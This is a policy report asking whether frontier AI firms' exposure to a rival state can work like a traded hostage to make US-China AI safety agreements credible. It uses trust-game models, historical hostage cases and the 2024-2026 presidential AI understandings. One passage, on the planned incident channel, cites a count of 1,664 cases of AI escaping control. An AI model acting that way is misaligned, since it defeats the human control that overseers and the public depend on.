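# Can frontier AI firms' exposure to rival states make safety agreements credible?

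## The question and the parties involved

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers, and the firms that sell them chips, minerals and data-centre space, mostly answer to either the United States or China. Some also have assets, suppliers or customers within the rival government's reach. An American chipmaker may earn much of its income from Chinese customers, and a Chinese developer may train its models on American chips. If one government agreed to limit advanced AI and then broke the agreement, the other could impose losses on these companies. The question is whether fear of those losses could make the two governments, or the companies themselves, keep their commitments.

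A safety commitment is a promise by a state or firm to limit, test, report on or secure advanced AI. No court can make Washington or Beijing keep such a promise. It is a credible commitment, one that others believe, only if keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. In May 2026 the US and Chinese presidents agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the dialogue remain an exchange of technical advice, with no discussion of red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Collateral is an older way to deal with a lack of trust.

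### Why rivals may want limits and still expect cheating

Both governments have selfish reasons to want some limits. MacCarthy and Schonander point to AI that helps attackers break into computer networks, makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, or fails inside critical infrastructure. Both governments have also signalled concern about losing control of general-purpose systems, according to *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade in China Focus.

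Suppose the United States and China have both promised to develop AI slowly and test it thoroughly. If Beijing keeps its promise, Washington can gain a lead by quietly speeding up, and if Beijing is cheating, Washington has to speed up to avoid falling behind, so speeding up looks better to Washington in either case. Officials in Beijing reason the same way about Washington. Both sides therefore speed up, neither gains a lead, and both end up in more danger than if they had kept the promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, sees one in military AI today. Neither side needs to be malicious, since each distrusts the other because it can see what the other would gain by breaking the promise.

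Whether the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the stakes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The winner receives a payoff A and the loser a smaller payoff B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each loses c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, but not if it is smaller.

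An example with invented numbers shows the difference. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, accelerating alone gains 2.

| What a country does | Its payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Its payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly, as does its rival | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates while its rival goes slowly | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerates, as does its rival | 5 | 3 |
| Goes slowly while its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

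With a shared loss of 1, cheating on an honest rival yields 7, while keeping the promise yields 6, so a promise alone is worth little. With a shared loss of 3, cheating on an honest rival yields only 5, so a country that was confident its rival would keep its promise would keep its own. It would still accelerate if it expected its rival to, because it would get 3 instead of 1. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is dangerous enough to belong in this class.

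Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that either game can arise. In their model a state either pauses or races, and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Two nearly level states will race if they fear a rival's lead more than catastrophe. As the perceived cost of catastrophe rises, both come to prefer a mutual pause, though each still worries about pausing alone. In a third case, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, so only the laggard's promise would need backing. Which case applies depends largely on what governments believe about the danger, which is hard to observe from outside.

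The American and Chinese governments may not hold the same beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume they do, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only the American government has so far promoted the narrative of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, American officials may be preparing for a Chinese push toward superintelligence that has not begun, and reassurance would be more useful than punishment.

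Repeated dealings often make cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. Abraham and colleagues show that repetition helps less with AGI, because AGI arrives only once and its arrival ends the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI seems unlikely to arrive in any given round, since the gains made before it arrives then count for more. A country that expects to win soon has less reason to care about its rival's goodwill. That is why there is interest in giving each side something else to lose.

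### From exchanged princes to company property

Rulers who could not rely on courts or goodwill used to hand over their own relatives as hostages. Chinese Text Project's *Yin Gong*, a chapter of the early chronicle *Zuo zhuan*, describes a quarrel in the eighth century BC between the king of Zhou and his minister, the duke of Zheng. The duke resented the king for favouring the lord of Guo. The king denied it, and each side sent a prince to live with the other. Then the king died, the Zhou court prepared to hand the government to the lord of Guo, and Zheng's troops carried off Zhou's grain twice in one year. The chronicler concluded that hostages do no good without good faith in the heart. The decision had also passed from the king who gave his word to his court.

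In medieval Europe, too, hostages were "given, not taken", according to *Hostages in the Middle Ages*. They secured treaties, wartime promises and financial deals. Parties often broke those agreements, but holders rarely executed the hostages, so a hostage could be fairly safe despite the formal threat. This doesn't prove the practice useless, since nobody can count the treaties that would have failed without it.

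A case from twelfth-century England shows how giving a hostage can fail to secure a promise. During the civil war, John Marshal promised King Stephen that he would surrender, and gave him his young son William as security. John then prepared for a siege by bringing in supplies and hiring troops. When Stephen threatened to kill William, John replied that he had another son and could have more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman blames the failure on Stephen, who misjudged how much William was worth to John.

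The modern sense of "hostage", a person whom a kidnapper seizes and threatens, is close to the opposite of this custom. Below, the word means anything of value that a party stands to lose if it breaks its promise, and refers to a person only where stated. The poster is the party that stands to lose the hostage, and the holder is the party that can take or destroy it. *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World* reports that governments of roughly equal power in the Greek and Roman world exchanged hostages. This is closer to the position of the United States and China than a conqueror's one-sided demand is.

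The economist Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, thought that modern states could learn from these customs. He suggested looking for present-day equivalents, however distasteful, where trust is absent and nobody can enforce a contract. He saw the nuclear balance of terror as one of them, a huge exchange of hostages. Keren and Raub, in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, treat posting a hostage or pledging a bond as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. A cheat still gains the lead but forfeits the bond, so cheating is no longer worthwhile if the expected loss outweighs the gain. The same bond works more easily in a trust dilemma, because each state already wants to keep its word and needs only some assurance that the other will too.

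That assurance may be scarcer than an understanding of AI's risks. An essay in China-US Focus says that both countries understand the risks well enough, and that the obstacle is a lack of trust. According to the essay, Western security practitioners expect rules and transparency to build trust over time, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a condition for starting. If the firms' exposure worked as a hostage, the two sides could start without settling that difference.

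### Four promises that are easy to confuse

An American developer might promise Chinese regulators that it will test each model before selling it in China, and lose access to the Chinese market if it breaks that promise. The firm makes the promise, controls whether it is kept and bears the loss, an arrangement close to ordinary regulation.

Two AI developers might back their promises to each other by each depositing money they would lose if they cheated. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) studies such pledges, or hostages, in business and links them to specialised investments that firms cannot undo. It distinguishes commitments, which partners make reciprocally to protect a relationship, from threats, which one party makes alone to gain an advantage. Much of what governments call leverage is a threat in this sense.

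Firms' property can serve as security for their government's promise to another state. For example, Washington might promise Beijing that no American developer will train a model above a certain size without outside testing. If Washington then allowed a breach, Beijing could close American companies' plants in China or shut out their products, and those companies would bear the loss even though Washington made the promise.

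A state could back its promise with its whole economic relationship with another state, so that a breach would put at risk all the trade, lending and investment between them. The penalty would be far larger than if only AI firms' exposure were at risk, but imposing it would also badly hurt the other state, which may therefore be slow to do so.

This report is mainly about promises that a state makes with its firms' property as security. The other arrangements are useful for comparison, but evidence about one arrangement doesn't automatically apply to another. For example, a government that would never risk all its trade with a rival might well accept the loss of one company's factory.

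### What a foreign government can reach

A firm's exposure consists of whatever a foreign government can cut off or seize. It comes in several kinds:

- **Fixed assets:** a company owns a factory or data centre on foreign soil, and the local police can lock its doors.
- **Sales:** Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more from China than from the United States, by the 2024 reporting that China Focus cites.
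- **Inputs:** China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and put export controls on them in 2025.
- **Staff and founders:** a founder holds a foreign passport or has family abroad, and that country's government can stop the founder from leaving.
- **Investors:** a foreign fund owns part of a developer, and the fund's government can order it to sell or to stop paying in.

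Suppliers belong in the picture because the developers themselves have few subsidiaries across the Pacific, in either direction, as China Focus observes.

The home state is the government that a firm mainly answers to. The host state is the foreign government to which the firm is exposed. For an American chipmaker with Chinese customers, the United States is the home state and China is the host state. For a Chinese developer that depends on American chips, the roles are reversed. The firm does not need to be on the host state's territory. China can hurt a manufacturer that has no office there by withholding minerals.

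### The firm that pays and the government that decides

John Marshal broke his promise, and his son William, the hostage, would have been killed for it. Company property is a weak guarantee for the same reason. The home state decides whether to honour an agreement, but the loss falls first on shareholders and employees who may have had no say. A firm could obey every safety rule and still lose its plant because a government laboratory at home had broken the agreement.

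An episode from June 2026 shows how little control a firm can have over the decision. The American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, MacCarthy and Schonander report, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to that model and to the more capable Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. In this case, a home state imposed a commercial loss on one of its leading developers for reasons of its own. China had no part in it, so the episode is not evidence of whether a host state's threats work.

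A firm's losses can still affect the government that makes the decisions, through lost taxes and jobs, lobbying, or the armed forces' dependence on the firm's products. The size of this effect is uncertain. In October 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, warned that export controls risked harming the industry, but the US government continued to restrict chip sales to China. Relations between a developer and its home state can also deteriorate. China Focus recounts that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company demanded guarantees about military use, and a government in such a dispute may care little about the company's losses abroad.

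Citing William Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft at Texas A&M University, the essay argues that states mostly act on each other's economies by changing the incentives of firms. Those firms have interests of their own. By the figures the essay cites, 81 percent of Japanese multinationals in China took at least one step to reduce their risk there between 2012 and 2022, but only 18 to 20 percent decoupled from the country, and 43 percent expanded elsewhere while keeping their Chinese operations. A company can thus reduce the exposure that serves as a hostage, or keep it in place against its government's wishes, without consulting either government. According to the essay, Norris also holds that no amount of economic pain makes a state give up an interest it regards as existential. If a government came to see leadership in AI that way, it might break the agreement even if it felt the full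 effect of its firms' losses.

Andrade is more hopeful about AI than about trade in general. Perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, most of them with close ties to the state, so a government can summon the people in charge by name. This makes it easier for a home state to enforce a promise on its own developers, but it doesn't make the state care more about what they lose.

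### What three theories predict

Commercial peace theory predicts that states with strong economic ties will fight less, because conflict would make them lose those ties. The political scientist Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory predicts that economic ties will restrain a dependent state only while it expects them to continue. The theory of weaponized interdependence predicts that a state that controls a hub in an economic network will use it to spy on others or cut them off.

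## When a hostage makes a promise believable

All three theories assume that a state will change course to avoid an economic loss. How large the loss has to be depends on what the state would gain by breaking its word. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, makes that comparison exact with a small model of a single promise, based on what economists call the trust game.

### The trust game

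The game has two players, and the first decides whether to trust the second. If the first player refuses, there is no deal and the second receives a payoff P. If the first player agrees, the second can keep its promise and receive R, or break it and receive T. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. The first player also prefers a kept promise to no deal, but prefers no deal to a broken promise.

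Suppose the second player gets 0 if there is no deal (P), 30 for keeping a promise (R) and 70 for breaking it (T). Once trusted, the second player can gain an extra 40 by cheating. The first player can foresee this and refuses to deal, so the second gets 0, although both would have done better with a kept promise. Raub calls this a one-sided prisoner's dilemma because only one player can cheat. An AI agreement between the United States and China would contain two of these games, since each government would have to trust the other.

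Raub then lets the second player post a hostage before the game starts. The hostage is worth K to the second player, who loses it only by breaking the promise. Cheating now yields T − K instead of T, so the second player does better by keeping its promise if K is larger than T − R. In the example, a hostage worth 41 is enough, because breaking the promise yields 29 and keeping it yields 30. The first player can now safely agree. The second player is willing to post the hostage because it expects to keep its promise, get the hostage back and collect 30 instead of 0.

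The party that gives a hostage may want the arrangement as badly as the party that receives it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would promise silence, but he would have reason to talk once he was free. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he had nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Schelling saw the same logic in company law. A corporation benefits from its "right" to be sued because few people would lend money to a company that no creditor could take to court. A government that wanted an AI agreement, and had no other way to convince its rival, might see some advantage in its firms' exposure.

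### Compensation, signals and laboratory tests

A hostage can compensate the party who holds it as well as bind the party who gives it. Raub's example is an employer who pays to train a new employee, knowing that the training will make the employee more attractive to other firms. A contract that makes the employee repay the cost if he leaves early discourages him from leaving, and it covers part of the employer's loss if he leaves anyway. Buying a house near the office also gives him a reason to stay, because changing jobs would mean moving again, but the house doesn't compensate the employer if he leaves.

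The employer may still infer from the house purchase that the employee expects no better offer elsewhere, because an employee who expected one would have more to lose by settling down. In Raub's fuller model, posting a hostage works as a signal only if a reliable party loses less by posting it than an unreliable one would.

Firms' exposure seems better suited to binding a government to its promise than to compensating the other side or signaling intent. A confiscated factory would be poor compensation for a rival's decisive lead in AI. Existing exposure is also a weak signal of whether a government means to keep a promise about AI, because companies built up their foreign business to make money. The signal would be stronger if the government encouraged its firms to stay exposed after signing an agreement.

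In *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, Raub and Keren (1993) tested a model of hostage posting in several experiments, and the results supported it. Reviewing those experiments and later ones, Raub reports that compensation had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. If officials react as the experimental subjects did, a hostage that only hurts its poster, without compensating the other side, may reassure that side less than the inequality suggests.

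In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) describe an experiment based on Schelling's kidnapper example, with 186 students in Bologna. The students played in pairs, and each could join a venture or stay out. If either stayed out, both received €4.50. If both joined, one player, chosen at random, controlled the proceeds. That player could share them, which gave each €6.50, or take €8.50 while the partner lost €1.

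After eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 students who had chosen to run off at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". In some conditions in later rounds, a player who learned that their partner was a hawk could pay €0.50 to fine them €4 after the venture ended. A hawk's bad record thus became a hostage. Running off gained a player €2, so the fine should have deterred hawks who expected to be fined more than half the times they ran off, and never when they didn't.

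Hawks mostly cheated each other when there was no fine. When the researchers revealed the labels automatically, hawks cooperated with each other more if a fine was possible, but still much less than doves did. When revealing the label was voluntary, pairs of hawks who both revealed theirs cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. But most hawks hid their labels, and they revealed them less often when a fine was possible.

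The hawks who volunteered may have been unusually ready to cooperate, so the automatic condition is a fairer test of a hostage's effect. It is also closer to the situation of companies whose foreign assets are already publicly known. But the stakes were a few euros, and each student made decisions only on their own behalf.

### Detection, punishment and arbitrary seizure

In Raub's simple model, the holder always takes the hostage after a breach and the poster feels the whole loss. Neither is safe to assume when a government makes the promise and a company owns the property. The following extension of the inequality is this report's own. It adds four quantities:

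- p is the chance that the holder detects a breach.
- q is the chance that the holder takes the hostage after detecting a breach.
- a is the weight that the home government gives to the firm's loss. At 1, a dollar lost to the firm counts as a dollar lost to the government. It could be higher if, say, the armed forces depend on the firm.
- s is the chance of arbitrary seizure, which is the same whether or not the government keeps its promise.

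A government that keeps its promise receives R but may still lose the hostage through arbitrary seizure, so its expected payoff is R − s·a·K. A government that breaks its promise receives T. It too may lose the hostage arbitrarily, and if it escapes that, it may lose the hostage as a penalty. Its expected payoff is T − [s + (1 − s)·p·q]·a·K. Comparing the two shows that the hostage binds if

p·q·(1 − s)·a·K > T − R.

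The term 1 − s appears because a threat to take something deters its owner only if the owner would otherwise keep it. If the hostage were certain to be seized anyway, its owner would lose nothing more by breaking the promise.

The government must also prefer the deal to no deal, which requires

R − P > s·a·K.

This second condition follows Raub's fuller model, in which a hostage can be too valuable to post if its owner might lose it even without cheating.

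In the earlier example, T − R is 40 and R − P is 30. Suppose the holder has an even chance of detecting a breach (p = 0.5) and would probably act on it (q = 0.8), and the home government counts half of the firm's loss (a = 0.5). The required hostage then depends on the risk of arbitrary seizure:

| Chance of arbitrary seizure (s) | To bind, the hostage must be worth more than | The government accepts the deal only if the hostage is worth less than |
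|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 222 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 286 | 200 |

Even without arbitrary seizure, the hostage must now be worth five times the gain from cheating. At s = 0.2, only a hostage worth between 250 and 300 both deters the government from cheating and is acceptable to it. At s = 0.3, no hostage does both, because any hostage large enough to deter cheating is too large for the government to put at risk. With these numbers, the deal becomes impossible once s passes about 0.23.

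Better detection can make the deal workable. If the chance of detection, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the chance of arbitrary seizure, s, stays at 0.3, a hostage worth about 159 is enough to make the promise believable, and the government will accept anything below 200. But if the chance of detecting a secret project is only one in twenty, the hostage would have to be worth more than 2,000, even with no arbitrary seizure.

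The weight a affects how large the hostage must be, but not whether a suitable size exists. A government that cares little about a firm is hard to deter by threatening the firm, but it also worries less about the risk of arbitrary seizure, so in principle a larger hostage makes up the difference. The firm, however, bears its losses in full. If a were 0.25 and s were 0.2, the hostage would have to exceed 500. The firm would then face an expected loss of more than 100 even if everyone at home complied, which would give it good reason to move its property out of reach.

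The limits in the last column also assume that refusing the deal keeps the property safe. Many firms already have factories or customers in the rival state, and refusing an AI agreement wouldn't remove that exposure. For these firms' governments, only the risk that the agreement adds counts against signing it. Using existing exposure as security therefore adds less risk than creating new exposure on purpose.

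### Why the holder should not want the hostage

A hostage works best when the party giving it values it highly and the party holding it has no use for it. Friedman uses a sale of rice to show how other kinds of security can tempt the holder. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels in a month at ten dollars each. If someone else offers rice at eight dollars before then, the buyer may refuse delivery. A cash deposit would discourage this, but the seller could keep the deposit and sell the rice to another customer. If the buyer leaves his eldest son with the seller instead, the buyer still wants the boy back, and the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

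Company property often fails the second half of that test. A data centre full of advanced chips would be a poor hostage, since a host state that seized it could use it to train its own models. Shutting out a foreign supplier may also appeal to a government that wants domestic firms to take over its customers. The holder's gain makes both punishment after a breach and arbitrary seizure more likely, so it raises both q and s. A supplier that the host state badly needs is safe from arbitrary exclusion, but it is probably safe after a breach too.

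Williamson studied partners who make such commitments to each other. Suppose a supplier builds a plant that can serve only one customer. The customer can then demand lower prices. If the customer has also invested in equipment that works only with the supplier's parts, the supplier can hurt it in return, so both have a reason to treat each other fairly. Williamson (1985) later extended the argument and, as Raub recounts, used the term "expropriation hazard" for the danger that the holder will simply take the hostage. Raub regards an exchange of hostages as the obvious remedy when both sides can cheat.

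Mutual exposure should make the United States and China less likely to seize each other's assets arbitrarily, because each can retaliate. But it may also weaken justified punishment. A government may hesitate to seize a plant even after a real breach if it expects the other side to deny the breach and retaliate. Mutual hostages work best when retaliation for arbitrary seizure is much more likely than retaliation for a justified penalty, which requires both governments to agree on what counts as a breach.

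The holder may also use the hostage in another dispute. Schelling gives the example of two countries negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars. One threatens to raise an unrelated tariff to get its way. The other is safer if its negotiators have no authority to discuss anything but cheese and cars. Property that secures an AI agreement has no such protection, because the host state can threaten it during a dispute over territory or trade. If the home state has kept its promise about AI, losing the property in that dispute counts as arbitrary seizure.

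### John Marshal's son and the problem of value

The bargain between King Stephen and John Marshal failed because John didn't value the hostage, his son William, enough. John was holding Newbury Castle for Stephen's rival, Matilda, and had promised to surrender it if no army relieved him within three days. According to Friedman, when Stephen threatened William, John said that he still had "the hammer and anvil" with which to make more sons. In terms of the inequality, John's gain from keeping the castle was larger than the value he put on William, discounted by the chance that Stephen would really kill him.

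It is hard to know how much of this was bluff. A father who loved his son might have said the same thing to convince Stephen that killing the boy would achieve nothing. The reply may also have been embellished, since it comes from a biography written shortly after the death of William, who had become one of the most powerful barons in England. Either way, Stephen had relied on how much the father valued his son, which he could not observe.

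Schelling thought the main drawback of exchanging hostages was that the enemy might doubt how much the hostage mattered to the sender. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War by imagining that every American five-year-old attended kindergarten in the Soviet Union. He thought this would remove any chance of an American nuclear attack, but he was not quite sure that the Soviet government would believe it. He was even less sure that Soviet leaders could convince Americans that a danger to Soviet children would restrain them.

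Washington's concern for a chipmaker's foreign sales is much harder to judge than a parent's concern for a child. Company accounts give some idea of K, but the value of a is a political judgement that can change with an election or a quarrel between the firm and its government. Governments also have reasons to misrepresent it. Before a deal, a government wants to appear to care a great deal about its firms so that the hostage seems large enough. After a breach, it wants to appear indifferent, as John did, because the other side is less likely to impose a penalty that seems pointless.

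Friedman compares the Marshal case with a Norse myth that is closer to a company's position. The gods wanted to tie up the wolf Fenrir and promised to free him if he failed to break the fetter. As security, the god Tyr put his right hand in the wolf's mouth. The gods did not free Fenrir, and Tyr lost his hand. They broke their promise even though detection and punishment were both certain, because as a group they wanted the wolf bound more than they wanted Tyr to keep his hand.

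### Why the holder would carry out the penalty

Stephen also had nothing to gain by killing William. It would not have made the castle easier to take, and he had come to like the boy. Schelling described the general problem in 1956. A threat is meant to prevent an act, so it no longer serves that purpose once the act has happened. Both sides then have an interest in finding a way to avoid carrying it out.

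A critical online summary of Williamson's paper rejects the whole argument on this ground. Game theorists call a plan subgame perfect if every step is in the interest of whoever has to take it when the time comes. The holder will harm the hostage or return it depending on which benefits the holder at that point, regardless of the original promise. Raub's simple game avoids the problem because the poster loses the hostage automatically, without any decision by the holder. Between states, somebody has to give the order, and if q is zero, no hostage is large enough.

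The objection is correct if the two sides never deal with each other again. A holder that expects further dealings may gain from imposing a penalty that also hurts itself, because its later threats will be easier to believe. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to protect in future claims. The United States and China will have many other disputes, and both have reputations with other countries. But concern for its reputation can also discourage a holder from imposing the penalty. Other foreign investors may see the closure of a plant as a warning about their own property, whatever the official reason for it. And if advanced AI gave one side a decisive lead, there might be few later dealings in which a reputation for toughness would help.

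Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into small ones. A threat to end all foreign aid to a country may be hard to believe because it would hurt both governments. A small cut for each misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that more will follow. A host state might similarly suspend one import licence after each missed inspection and keep the closure of a plant in reserve. This works better against gradual breaches, such as delays in reporting or repeated refusals to admit inspectors, than against one secret training run that gives the cheat a lasting lead. Schelling noted that a party under threat can also cheat in small steps, each too minor to trigger a response.

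A precise agreement leaves the holder less room to back down, because vague limits let both sides agree later that nobody quite crossed them. The penalty has to be visible too. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that European countries with sound policies would get more aid and others less, but it had not set baseline amounts. Nobody could have told afterwards whether it had punished anyone, so the announcement was not very believable.

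When the promised behaviour is hard to see, a precise test for a breach may have to rely on something easier to observe. Someone who bribes a voter in a secret ballot can't check the vote, so Schelling suggested paying only if the briber's candidate wins. An AI agreement might similarly treat a large unexplained purchase of chips as a breach, because officials can trace chips more easily than they can observe what runs on them. Such substitutes raise the chance of detecting a breach (p in the inequality), but also the chance of punishing a government that has kept its word (s).

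Some people punish others even when doing so loses them money. In the Bologna experiment, a player interested only in money would never have spent €0.50 on a fine after the venture was over, but the possibility of a fine still made hawks more cooperative. Ellingsen and Johannesson, in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, found in other experiments that promises were more credible than threats. In the model they built to explain this, a concern for fairness makes people's promises more believable but their threats to punish less so. Friedman suggests that Stephen, who fits that pattern, might have done better in the war if he had been the kind of man who would kill the boy, since John would then have been less willing to cheat him. It is difficult to predict from laboratory experiments whether a government will act like Stephen or like an angry student, so its past conduct is better evidence.

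### Five conditions for firms' exposure

Firms' exposure can make a government's safety commitment credible only if it meets five conditions.

1. Value to the decider: the home government must care enough about the firm's loss for it to outweigh the gain from cheating. A large figure in a company's accounts doesn't establish this. Better evidence would be a government that changed a policy it cared about because its firms were suffering, so firms' influence on governments matters as much as their sales.
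2. Reach: the host state must be able to impose the loss, whether or not the firm is on its territory. If the firm can find another supplier or customer within months, K is only the cost of switching.
3. Detection: the host state must have a good chance of noticing a breach, by whatever methods the agreement allows, and it must notice while a penalty can still affect the outcome.
4. Forfeiture only on breach: the firm must expect to lose its property if its government cheats and to keep it otherwise. A record of seizures shows that a host state is able and willing to act, but if those seizures had nothing to do with broken promises, it is evidence of a high s as well as a high q.
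5. Durability: the hostage must remain in place, and remain large enough, for as long as the promise is meant to last. The nuclear balance of terror that Schelling compared to an exchange of hostages is stable only while neither side can destroy the other's power to strike back, and a firm's exposure is similarly useless if the firm can withdraw before its government cheats. The gain from cheating may also grow as AI improves, which is the power shift problem. If T − R doubled to 80 in the example with s at 0.2, the hostage would have to exceed 500, while the government would still accept nothing above 300.

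## What has been agreed on AI and whether a breach could be seen

A government can punish cheating only if it can point to a rule and show that the other side broke it. American and Chinese presidents have reached understandings on AI at four meetings since November 2024, but they mostly agreed to keep talking. Only two of their promises would limit what either side does, and both concern military decisions, where outsiders can see very little.

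### What the presidents have agreed

In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Software that could order a launch on its own would plainly break that promise. It is less clear whether a leader with a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still be in control. Biden and Xi set up no inspections and named no penalty. The promise may hold anyway, because neither government has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war. In the trust game, this means the gain from breaking the promise, T − R, is small, so the promise needs little or no hostage.

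Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Officials from the two countries had already met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. The talks planned for September 2026 would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). If either government broke this promise by refusing to meet, the other would notice at once but would lose only the chance to talk.

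The two presidents went slightly further in Washington in late September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), described the same two steps but called the technology "super intelligence". That is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the wording doesn't limit the channel to systems far beyond human ability.

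The channel could become the most useful of these agreements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no public document explains who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

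The missing threshold matters because incidents are common. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September talks, cites a count by the British organisation CLTR of 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August, 306 of them in July. Reporting every case would make the serious ones hard to find, but without a threshold a government could report none and claim that none was serious enough. According to the commentary, the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China objects to letting one side define it alone.

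Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, proposed firmer rules in its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for the November round to settle which incidents each side must report, how soon and with what information, and to agree on consequences for a government that fails to report. This is closer to a penalty clause than anything the two governments have published, but it is a commentator's proposal and doesn't specify the consequences.

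Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, which he called a major achievement of the trip. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, then refers only to "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target would break the broader version but might not break the narrower one.

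China's published account is even vaguer. The official report in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work nine days after the meeting. An American official's television interview is therefore a weak basis for accusing Beijing of a breach.

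It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a round. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as set for November. Officials may count the presidents' conversation as that round. Either way, the two governments have not announced a shared testing method or a definition of a reportable incident.

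| Meeting | What the leaders promised | What would break the promise | Whether the other side would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Software that can order a launch by itself | Probably only through spies or a leak |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Refusing to meet | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another round in November and a channel for incidents | Refusing to meet or to set up the channel; perhaps hiding a serious incident | Yes for the first two, often no for a hidden incident |
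| Shenzhen, November 2026, by Bessent's account | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | A major military action that no human approved | Perhaps afterwards, if at all |

None of these promises carries a stated penalty, and Trump has shown little interest in stricter ones. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. A president who values the lead so highly sees a large gain from breaking any agreement that slows his country down, so the hostage would also have to be large.

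### What companies have promised

The companies' own promises are more detailed. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a plan for assessing severe risks, to set thresholds for those risks, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

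METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in its 2025 report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and none of them was Chinese. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but it is harder to check whether the company follows it, because the company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy.

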